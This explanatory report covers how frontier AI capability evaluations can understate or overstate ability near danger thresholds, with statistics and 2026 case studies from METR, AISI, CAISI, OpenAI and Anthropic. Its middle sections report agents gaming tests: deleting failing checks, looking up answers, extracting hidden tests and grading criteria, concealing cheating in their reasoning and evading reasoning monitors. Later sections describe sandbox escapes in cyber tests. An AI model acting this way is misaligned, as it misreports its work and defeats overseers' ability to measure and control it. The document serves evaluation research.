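Testers can always try another prompt or a larger budget, so they need a rule for when to stop. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", based on whether increasing the budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. Testers could apply the same rule to scaffolds and training, improving them until the score stops rising.

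When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked whether any plausible correction to the model's score would change its conclusion. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting runs in which the model cheated as successes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing, so it did not need a precise estimate. It would have had to work much more carefully if the measured horizon had been 15 hours.

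Evaluators also often have little time. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Elicitation takes repeated trial and error, so a low score produced under such a deadline is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability.

Some critics object that maximal elicitation simulates an unrealistic attacker. Most real attackers have limited money and patience, and they have to get around the safeguards on the public version of a model. Bowley (2026) points out in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best run by Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones took around 10 hours, longer than a human expert would have needed. He adds that the most common and successful attacks still target people rather than rely on technical sophistication.

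The objection is weak for tokens and scaffolds. Such a run costs under $100, which is very little for a criminal gang, and AISI notes that using a larger budget takes no particular technical skill. The settings that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also made the test cheaper, and an ordinary attacker could use them too.

A low score is much stronger evidence that a closed model lacks a capability when testers have removed the model's safeguards or retrained it, which few outsiders could do. A low score on the public version may only show that the safeguards work, so it does not rule out the capability.

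For the thresholds on automated AI research, the most important user is the developer rather than an attacker. The developer's staff have the best scaffolds, unrestricted versions of the model and very large budgets, so the maximal score is probably the most realistic one.

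## When does a high score overstate what a model can do?

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. If testers ask it to repair the leap-year function, it might delete the check that fails, copy the corrected function from a newer release of the library, or write code that returns the right day only for the dates in the tests. The scorer would record a success each time, although the agent has not shown that it can fix the bug.

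A high score can overstate what a model can do when the model passes tasks without solving the intended problem, which evaluators call cheating or reward hacking. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe cases from records of past tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, agents installed newer versions of the software that already contained the fix, or disabled the lines of code that check for errors. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, they searched the web for the flags and for published walkthroughs. CVE-Bench requires agents to attack a server through one particular known flaw, but some crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead. Those attacks were counted as successes in 4.8% of CVE-Bench runs. The other cheats accounted for well under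 1% of runs on their benchmarks, though NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, cautions that its review may have missed some.

### Why agents find shortcuts

A model answering a multiple-choice question can do little except answer it, but an agent can run code and often reach the internet. NIST points out that running code opens up many new solutions that a task's designer did not intend. Agents that are better at programming and hacking can use more of them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encoded answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failed ones. A weaker model would probably not have identified the benchmark.

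Training on automatically scored tasks may encourage this behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. If deleting a failing check earns the same reward as repairing the function, training strengthens the deletion too. METR suggested this explanation in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and some later evidence supports it. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what the model o3 did when human instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

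Stronger agents can find more shortcuts, but they don't always take them more often. Rogero compares several studies of coding agents. In two of them, more capable models generally cheated more, though OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third found that more capable models cheated less. Differences in training probably matter more than ability. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports recent tests by the start-up Gray Swan, in which the cheating rate across 25 scenarios was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

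The low figure for Astra is encouraging, but it may not hold on harder tasks, and tests for dangerous capabilities rely on the hardest tasks available. Results from another benchmark in Rogero's review show that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

### What testers have found

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. METR tried this in 2025, and Rogero reprints the results:

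| Instruction | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 80% |
| A request to stick to approaches the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A polite request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A plea to avoid shortcuts because the code will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

None of the instructions came close to solving the problem. The differences between them may mean little. With 20 attempts per instruction, for example, a gap of ten percentage points would be only two runs. But METR said in its 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

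METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. In one test, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. On an early version, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, often by trying to steal the grading criteria from the testing software.

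Cheating also affected the time-horizon suite. On tasks that take a person more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had passed, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The suite has few tasks this long, so false successes on them can badly distort the estimated horizon. METR had already removed or rewritten some tasks in January because they were easy to cheat on, as it explained when it released the larger suite.

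A coding benchmark can overstate ability much more when its answers are public. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Rogero reports that the auditor judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful runs. If a model passed 80% of the tasks but looked up the answer in 63% of those successes, it would have solved only about 30% of the tasks on its own. It might have solved some of the tasks it looked up without doing so, but we can't tell how many from the score.

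AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where each task has rules about what the agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat. Common methods were searching the web for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

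That figure counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published results by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught. CAISI's much lower percentages count only runs in which cheating produced a passing result, so they don't show that the models CAISI tested tried to cheat less often.

### One model, three time horizons

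In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR then had to decide how to score these runs. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Let h be the share of honest successes (0.4), c the share of runs with cheating (0.3), and q the chance that the agent would have succeeded in those runs if no shortcut had been available. Its real success rate is then h + qc. Nobody can observe q, but every scoring rule assumes a value for it:

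| Treatment of cheating | Assumed value of q | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 0 | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | h/(1 − c), the success rate in honest runs | 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 1 | 70% | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is right if the agent cheats only when it is stuck, but it understates the agent's ability if the agent sometimes cheats to save time on a task it could have done properly.

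Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well in them as it did in its honest runs. That is doubtful if agents cheat more on tasks that are hard for them. Discarding runs also left METR with no results for Sol on several informative long tasks. The upper limit of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the runs in which Sol cheated as successes assumes either that it would have solved all of those tasks honestly or that taking a shortcut is as good as doing the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the resulting figure of over 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview.

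The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that would be more than two and a half years of progress. But the underlying scores may differ much less. If Sol's success curve had the same slope as that of Claude Opus 4.5 (b = 0.4), a horizon of 11.3 hours would mean solving 45% of 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours would mean solving 84%. Scoring about four in ten 16-hour runs differently would be enough to move the estimate from one horizon to the other.

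Counting cheating as success raised earlier models' time horizons much less than Sol's. It multiplied GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by about 1.5. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4's horizon rose from 5.7 hours to 13, but this is an AI-generated news report and weak evidence. The effect was larger for Sol because it cheated often and the suite had few hard tasks left.

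METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range the suite can measure, and the middle one is based on too little data. The lowest, 11.3 hours, would still be too high if the reviewers missed any cheating that was counted as a success.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That inference is reasonable for a typical new model, but the trend would not help identify a model that departed from it, so the conclusion depends largely on OpenAI's own scores.

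### How reviewers catch cheating

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how to build a system that, like METR's, flags suspicious runs for human reviewers. CAISI began with AI reviewers that flagged too much and might, for example, flag every web search. People checked the flagged runs and used the AI reviewers' mistakes to refine the criteria. CAISI also had several AI reviewers judge each run and combined their verdicts, because any one of them occasionally makes a mistake.

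The AI reviewers did much better when they could see the intended solution. In capture-the-flag challenges, designers hide flags in so many ways that a reviewer without the solution can easily mistake honest work for cheating. Clearer rules also helped. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench had banned agents from looking up any further details of the flaw, even though human researchers often download the target's source code. The new rules allow agents to download the code but still forbid looking up a published exploit. An agent may still break such a rule, but reviewers can at least agree on whether it did.

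Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to detect cheating. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so a false answer is not necessarily a lie.

A model's written reasoning is more useful, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. In other cases, the reasoning discussed whether something would be cheating, and the model then did it anyway. These results can be consistent with METR (2025), which found that reasoning usually reveals when a model relies on a clue. Those clues required step-by-step reasoning, and monitors detect complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning, whereas searching the web for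 a flag takes hardly any reasoning. A reviewer can still see the search in the record of the agent's actions, so it makes sense to monitor both the reasoning and the actions.

A model's reasoning may also become less informative. According to Rogero, models can learn to hide their intentions while still cheating if developers use a reasoning monitor as part of the training signal. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that in some tests the model is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring.

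Overstated scores are hardest to detect when every action looks like honest work. Suppose testers ask an agent to speed up a scientific program, and the agent removes a correction that matters only for unusual inputs. The program runs faster and passes all the tests. A reviewer who knows the field might see at once that the result is worthless, but a general programmer might mistake the change for a clever optimisation. In 2025 METR raised this problem even for tasks that a program can score, because people may need specialist knowledge to judge what an agent has done. As tasks grow longer, reviewers have more to read and fewer people can judge the work.

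Even a good review misses some false successes. METR rejected 16% of the apparent successes on its long tasks. If that review caught four-fifths of the false ones, then 20% of the apparent successes were false, and about one in 20 of those it accepted would still be false. Nobody knows the true detection rate, because testers can measure it only on cases of cheating they have already identified. AISI tests its monitor this way, so it treats its figures as lower bounds. It also warns that checking slows evaluations down, which is a problem when developers want to release a model quickly.

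### Is a working shortcut evidence of ability?

Penalising an agent for finding a route the designer overlooked may seem odd, especially in a hacking test, because hackers look for such routes and no criminal would follow a tester's rules. An agent that can steal the expected answer from a protected scorer has also done something difficult. CAISI accepts part of this argument, warning that tests forbidding legitimate strategies may not show what a model could do in realistic conditions.

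But a shortcut is usually evidence of a different ability from the one the test is meant to measure. An agent that crashes a server has shown that it can take the server offline, which would matter to a company that depends on it, but not that it can exploit the flaw to gain control of the machine. An agent that finds a published walkthrough has shown even less, because undiscovered flaws have no walkthroughs. An ordinary company's network also has no hidden tests like the ones Sol extracted.

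Some shortcuts show abilities more alarming than those the task requires. An agent that attacks the machine it is running on, or leaves the test to look for answers, has shown an ability that matters a great deal for judging whether its developer can contain it. Testers should record this as a separate finding about the model's hacking ability and willingness to break rules, because adding it to a software engineering score would hide both.

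The case for counting shortcuts as successes is weakest for automated AI research. A faked improvement does nothing to advance research, whereas an attacker who gets into a network by an unexpected route has still got in. If only an expert can recognise the fakes among an agent's results, the developer has to pay experts to check every result, and the agent speeds up research by less than its score suggests.

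## Why is a score near a danger threshold hard to interpret?

When an agent is near a danger threshold, a small error in its score can change the conclusion, even if testers gave it a generous token budget and a good scaffold and reviewers threw out every run in which it cheated. If the agent is far below the threshold, even a large error would not change the conclusion.

### Ten runs of one test

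On AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and a later version finished 6 of 10. The difference could be due to chance, because an agent's results vary even when its ability doesn't change. The exact 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and from 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so the two overlap widely. If the versions were equally good and chance alone had divided the nine successes between them, the later one would have got six or more 18% of the time. Testers would need about 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

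The formula most people use for error bars makes small tests look more precise than they are. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, and ten results are not many. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. Even with 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. For ten runs, the choice makes this much difference:

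| Successes in 10 runs | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |

The row for zero successes matters most when testers want to rule out a dangerous capability. The usual interval has zero width there, which would mean that the agent can never succeed. But an agent that succeeds in a quarter of its runs would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Testers who only need an upper limit on the true success rate can put the whole 5% allowance for error on that side, and the exact method then gives an upper limit of about 26%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need 299 runs with no successes.

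Small samples are enough when results are extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy range, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% by the same one-sided method.

### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

Forty runs on The Last Ones would cost only a few thousand dollars at the price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6. But they would show only how often the agent finishes that one network, and a danger threshold concerns many networks.

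Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. Suppose testers draw M tasks at random from some larger population and run the agent N times on each. Let τ² be the variance of the agent's success rate from task to task, and w the average variance between runs of the same task. The variance of the average score is then

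(τ² + w/N) / M

More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

The first term can be large. GPT-5 always passed about a third of METR's mid-length tasks and always failed another third. If we assume that it passed each of the remaining tasks half the time, τ² is 1/6 and w is 1/12. By the formula, METR's usual 60 runs, six on each of ten tasks, then estimate how the model would do on new tasks of this length about as precisely as a single run on each of 14 tasks would.

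Testers who treat repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks can be badly overconfident. In an artificial example by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and passes 48% of the runs. The correct standard error, a measure of how far such an average typically falls from the truth, is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points.

Real suites also contain fewer independent tasks than their size suggests. The 228 tasks in METR's January suite belong to only 79 families, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and an agent that can do one task in a family is likely to do well on the others. At the hard end, a single task can change the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

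The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note, one of the time-horizon study's main authors had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 (METR, 2026). If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, this result could not have shown which side of it the model was on. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but knowing that a model is slightly better than its predecessor doesn't show whether it has crossed a fixed threshold.

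### When an attacker can try again

An agent that succeeds at a dangerous task only 2% of the time can still be a threat if an attacker can run it repeatedly. If p is its chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 2% and k = 100, that is 87%. A test with ten runs would record no successes 82% of the time, so testers would probably miss an ability that usually works for an attacker who tries 100 times.

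Whether 2% is dangerous depends on what a failure costs. Suppose each failed try carries a probability d that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. Each try succeeds with probability p, ends the attack with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. An attacker who keeps going therefore succeeds in the end with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d). The detection rates below are invented for illustration:

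| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Agent succeeding 2% of the time | Agent succeeding 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 98% |
| 10% | 17% | 81% |
| 50% | 4% | 46% |
| 100% | 2% | 30% |

Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer is in the top row because nobody else can see their failed attempts. Someone trying to get into a closely watched bank is near the bottom, so the two cases need different pass marks.

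These figures assume that each attempt is independent. But agents tend to either pass or fail a given task every time, so an attacker whose agent succeeds 2% of the time may do better to attack a hundred targets once each than one target a hundred times.

The number of attempts can also change whether one model looks stronger than another. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of an open-weight model, Qwen, on about 500 business tasks such as bookings and bank support. Extra training had raised the success rate on single attempts by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of task. But when they counted tasks solved at least once in five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts it almost disappeared. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do. For an attacker who can keep retrying, the two versions would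 be about equally useful.

A danger test should therefore report more than an average. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends publishing the spread between runs, the worst case, and the frequency of serious security failures. In a test for hacking ability, the worst case is the run in which the agent hacks most successfully.

However, rare successes need careful checking. The same paper describes an imaginary benchmark in which an agent writes a tool to find bugs in a program, the tool crashes because of its own bug, and the scorer counts the crash as finding a bug in the program. If an agent really succeeds in 2% of runs and the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, about a third of the recorded successes are false.

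### What testers believed beforehand

Even when we know a test's error rates, how we should interpret a result depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of safe models pass a test, but so do 30% of dangerous ones. If 20 of every 100 models like the one being tested are dangerous, then 76 of the 80 safe models and 6 of the 20 dangerous ones will pass. Of the 82 that pass, 6 are dangerous, or about 7%. If 50 of the 100 were dangerous instead, a model that passed would have a 24% chance of being dangerous.

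| Chance of danger before the test | After a clear result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 42% |
| 20% | 7% | 78% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 80% | 56% | 98% |

A clear result always divides the odds of danger by about 3.2 (0.95/0.30), which is enough when the starting odds are low. But each new model is usually somewhat more capable than the last, so the starting odds rise with each release, and a clear result on the same test that was reassuring for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's.

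The starting estimate of the danger is a judgment based on earlier models, the general trend and whatever the developer knows about training. A developer and an outside critic who start from different estimates can agree on every test result and still disagree about the danger, and arguing about the test will do little to settle it.

The 30% is also a guess. To measure it, testers would need models they knew to be dangerous. Models with abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden can stand in for these, but only roughly. Poor elicitation also raises the figure. If a small token budget led the test to clear 60% of dangerous models instead of 30%, passing the test would lower the probability that a model is dangerous only from 50% to 39%.

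### How far away is the threshold?

Developers want to know whether a model is below a danger threshold and by how much. Measuring that distance requires an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts of the thing measured, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Benchmark scores are not an interval scale for ability. A model may need only a small improvement to rise from 40% to 50% if the suite contains many tasks of about that difficulty, but a very large one to rise from 90% to 95%. Scores can rank models fairly well, but they cannot show that a model is halfway to a threshold.

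A score near a danger threshold is still hard to interpret when ability is expressed in hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the time horizon, such as successive doublings, are not equal steps in difficulty. An index that combines many benchmarks has the same problem, because the size of its steps depends on the statistical assumptions used to build it.

This matters for Anthropic's automated research threshold, which includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Measuring that pace requires a unit of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved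 on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

A doubling lies well inside that interval, so sampling error alone leaves the question open. The choice of scale adds to the doubt. If the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 39 on some index, the second gain is 1.9 times the first. On an index that used the square roots of those scores (3.16, 4.47 and 6.24), the second gain would be only about 1.4 times the first. Both indexes put the models in the same order, so the order can't show which index is right.

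METR judged that AI caused most of the acceleration, but how much of it counts towards the threshold depends partly on wording. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared the report with Anthropic's policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zvi gives a wider range for the overall acceleration, roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

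The index is also only a proxy for the pace of research, and other proxies give very different estimates. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Even if it were accurate, research would not necessarily speed up by as much.

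Time horizons are also hard to convert into research speed. METR says this requires data on how long people spend giving instructions, waiting for the model, checking its output and writing code themselves. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer.

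A proxy can also fail because the threat requires skills the proxy doesn't test. METR found that horizons on visual computer tasks, such as using a program by looking at the screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks would manage only three to eight minutes on visual ones. If an attack depends on a visual step, the software score overstates the danger.

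When a model solves nearly every task in a test suite, testers can't tell even roughly how far its abilities are from a danger threshold. The score gives only a lower bound on those abilities, so it may prove that the model has passed a threshold but can never prove that the model is still below one.

### Setting the alarm early

One response is a safety margin. Developers choose a score well below the level they fear and act when a model reaches it. This reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, but increases the number of false alarms. Suppose, as an illustration, that a true success rate of 50% on a cyber range would be dangerous and 20% would not:

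| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of flagging the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more successes in 10 runs | 38% | 3% |
| 3 or more in 10 | 5% | 32% |
| 2 or more in 10 | 1% | 62% |
| 14 or more in 40 | 2% | 2% |

With ten runs, testers can keep either misses or false alarms low, but not both. On this particular range, 40 runs are enough to do both, so a wide margin partly makes up for a lack of data. More runs would not help, though, if performance on the range is a poor predictor of performance on real networks.

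A margin must also allow for weak elicitation and for progress before the next test. Suppose a developer considers a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, dangerous and tests its models every six months. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow 3.2-fold between tests. METR's estimates have historically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and a larger token budget lengthened horizons sevenfold on AISI's hacking tasks. Multiplying 3.2 by 2 and by 7 gives a margin of about 45. The developer would then have to set its alarm at less than four hours, a level that models had already passed in 2025.

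This is pessimistic, since the three errors are unlikely to be at their worst together. But the developer would need to know how large the errors usually are to justify a narrower margin. Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer because it couldn't say how wide the buffer should be.

The safeguards that a false alarm triggers take engineers away from other work, delay useful products and often block legitimate users, including security teams that need a strong model to find flaws before attackers do. If most alarms are false, staff may also stop taking them seriously.

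### Treating "cannot rule out" as crossed

Developers can instead act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless the evidence shows that it hasn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken precautions on this basis.

Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that failing to protect a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one, and that the safeguards work. The safeguards are then worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. In the earlier example, a clear test result lowered the chance of danger from 20% to 7%, which is still above 5%, so the developer should add the safeguards whatever the test shows. The test may still be worth running to find out which safeguards the model needs.

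Whether to act on a doubtful score depends on how disruptive the required response is. At OpenAI's Critical level, the required response is to halt development, and a needless halt does far more harm than an unnecessary monitoring system. If missing the danger were only four times as bad as a halt, halting would be justified only above a 25% chance of danger. A doubtful score could therefore justify tightening access to a model without justifying a halt to its development.

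This rule's main weakness is that it becomes less informative as tests saturate. Once models solve all the available tasks, developers can rule out very little, so every new model ends up in the same category, whether it has just outgrown the tests or is far more dangerous.

The rule also gives a company that wants to avoid the extra safeguards a reason to pay for harder tests, which might show that its model is safe. But it also gives the company a reason to stop elicitation early, because a dangerous capability is easier to "rule out" when the agent has a small budget. Outsiders can't tell which the company did unless it publishes how it ran the tests.

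### Combining several kinds of evidence

Testers can also look beyond the score by building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI model, it might combine capability tests with a forecast from earlier models, records of how people use the model, and evidence that safeguards would stop an attack. METR's risk assessments already work in roughly this way. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists the assessments' initial sources of evidence as real-world impacts, capability tests, extrapolation and information from developers.

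Suppose the Bayesian example had three independent checks, each of which clears 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. Only 2.7% of dangerous models would pass all three (0.3³). If the chance that a model is dangerous was 50% beforehand, passing all three checks would lower it to 3%, compared with 24% after passing one.

Real checks are rarely independent. The tests, the forecast and the developer's account could all be wrong for the same reason, for instance if nobody has found the right way to prompt the model. If a shared fault made all three checks pass 10% of dangerous models, and the checks worked independently for the rest, a model that passed all three would still have a 13% chance of being dangerous. A fourth check with the same fault would barely lower that chance. Adding one quite different kind of evidence usually helps more than adding several more tests of the same kind.

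Requiring a model to pass several checks also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of safe models and the checks are independent, a developer that requires three clear results would flag 14% of safe models (1 − 0.95³). The developer could instead let strong evidence of one kind outweigh a weak result of another, but someone would then have to decide how much each piece of evidence counts, and that person may want the model released.

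Good evidence also takes time and access. METR's investigation of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, far longer than most evaluators get before a release. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers can therefore check only part of the argument.

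## What happened when models came close to a threshold?

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide how dangerous its models' hacking abilities had become, and Anthropic had to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research. Scores didn't settle either question, so people at both companies had to judge what incomplete evidence implied and act before they could get more.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

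On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and applied its safeguards for High cyber ability for the first time. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold", an early-warning score. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, because the tests lacked the defences and clutter of real networks.

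GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, although it improved very little on its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in two of them. It did no better on capture-the-flag challenges, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, where GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gain was about three runs in 102 and could easily be chance. Yet OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for the High threshold.

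The gain on OpenAI's simulated networks was larger, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. But a scenario counts as solved if the agent succeeds in any of 16 attempts, so an agent with a 5% chance per attempt would get credit 56% of the time. Although this rule is sensible for an early warning, a scenario counted as solved is poor evidence that a model can attack reliably.

The result in one of the three unsolved scenarios depended on the scoring rules. The agent had to get past software that watches for intruders. It set off too many alerts, but then found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts, and took the flag. OpenAI called this route realistic but unintended, closed it, and recorded a failure when the agent couldn't find another.

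The model looked less capable in outside testing, where it completed none of the long attack scenarios set by the security testing company Irregular. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as a "conservative deployment posture" and finds the model strong on bounded tasks but weak at long plans and at evading detection. Fortune (2026) quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the model was the company's first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. This was a stronger claim than OpenAI made in the system card.

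OpenAI could act on such limited evidence because its response was fairly mild. Logged-in users kept access to the model's cyber abilities by default, and only those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The Critical threshold calls for a much more disruptive response, a halt to development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

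OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also stopped for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These delays were also a response to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

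On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes the evidence. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives an agent 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it recalled from memory.

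OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. These results are better evidence than a perfect score on old flaws, because Astra could not have memorised the answers.

The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests at OpenAI in which Astra tried to break into widely used products. Staff gave Astra the source code, some standard tools and a goal. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a browser and could run commands outside its sandbox, the barrier meant to contain such attacks. Experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which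 took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

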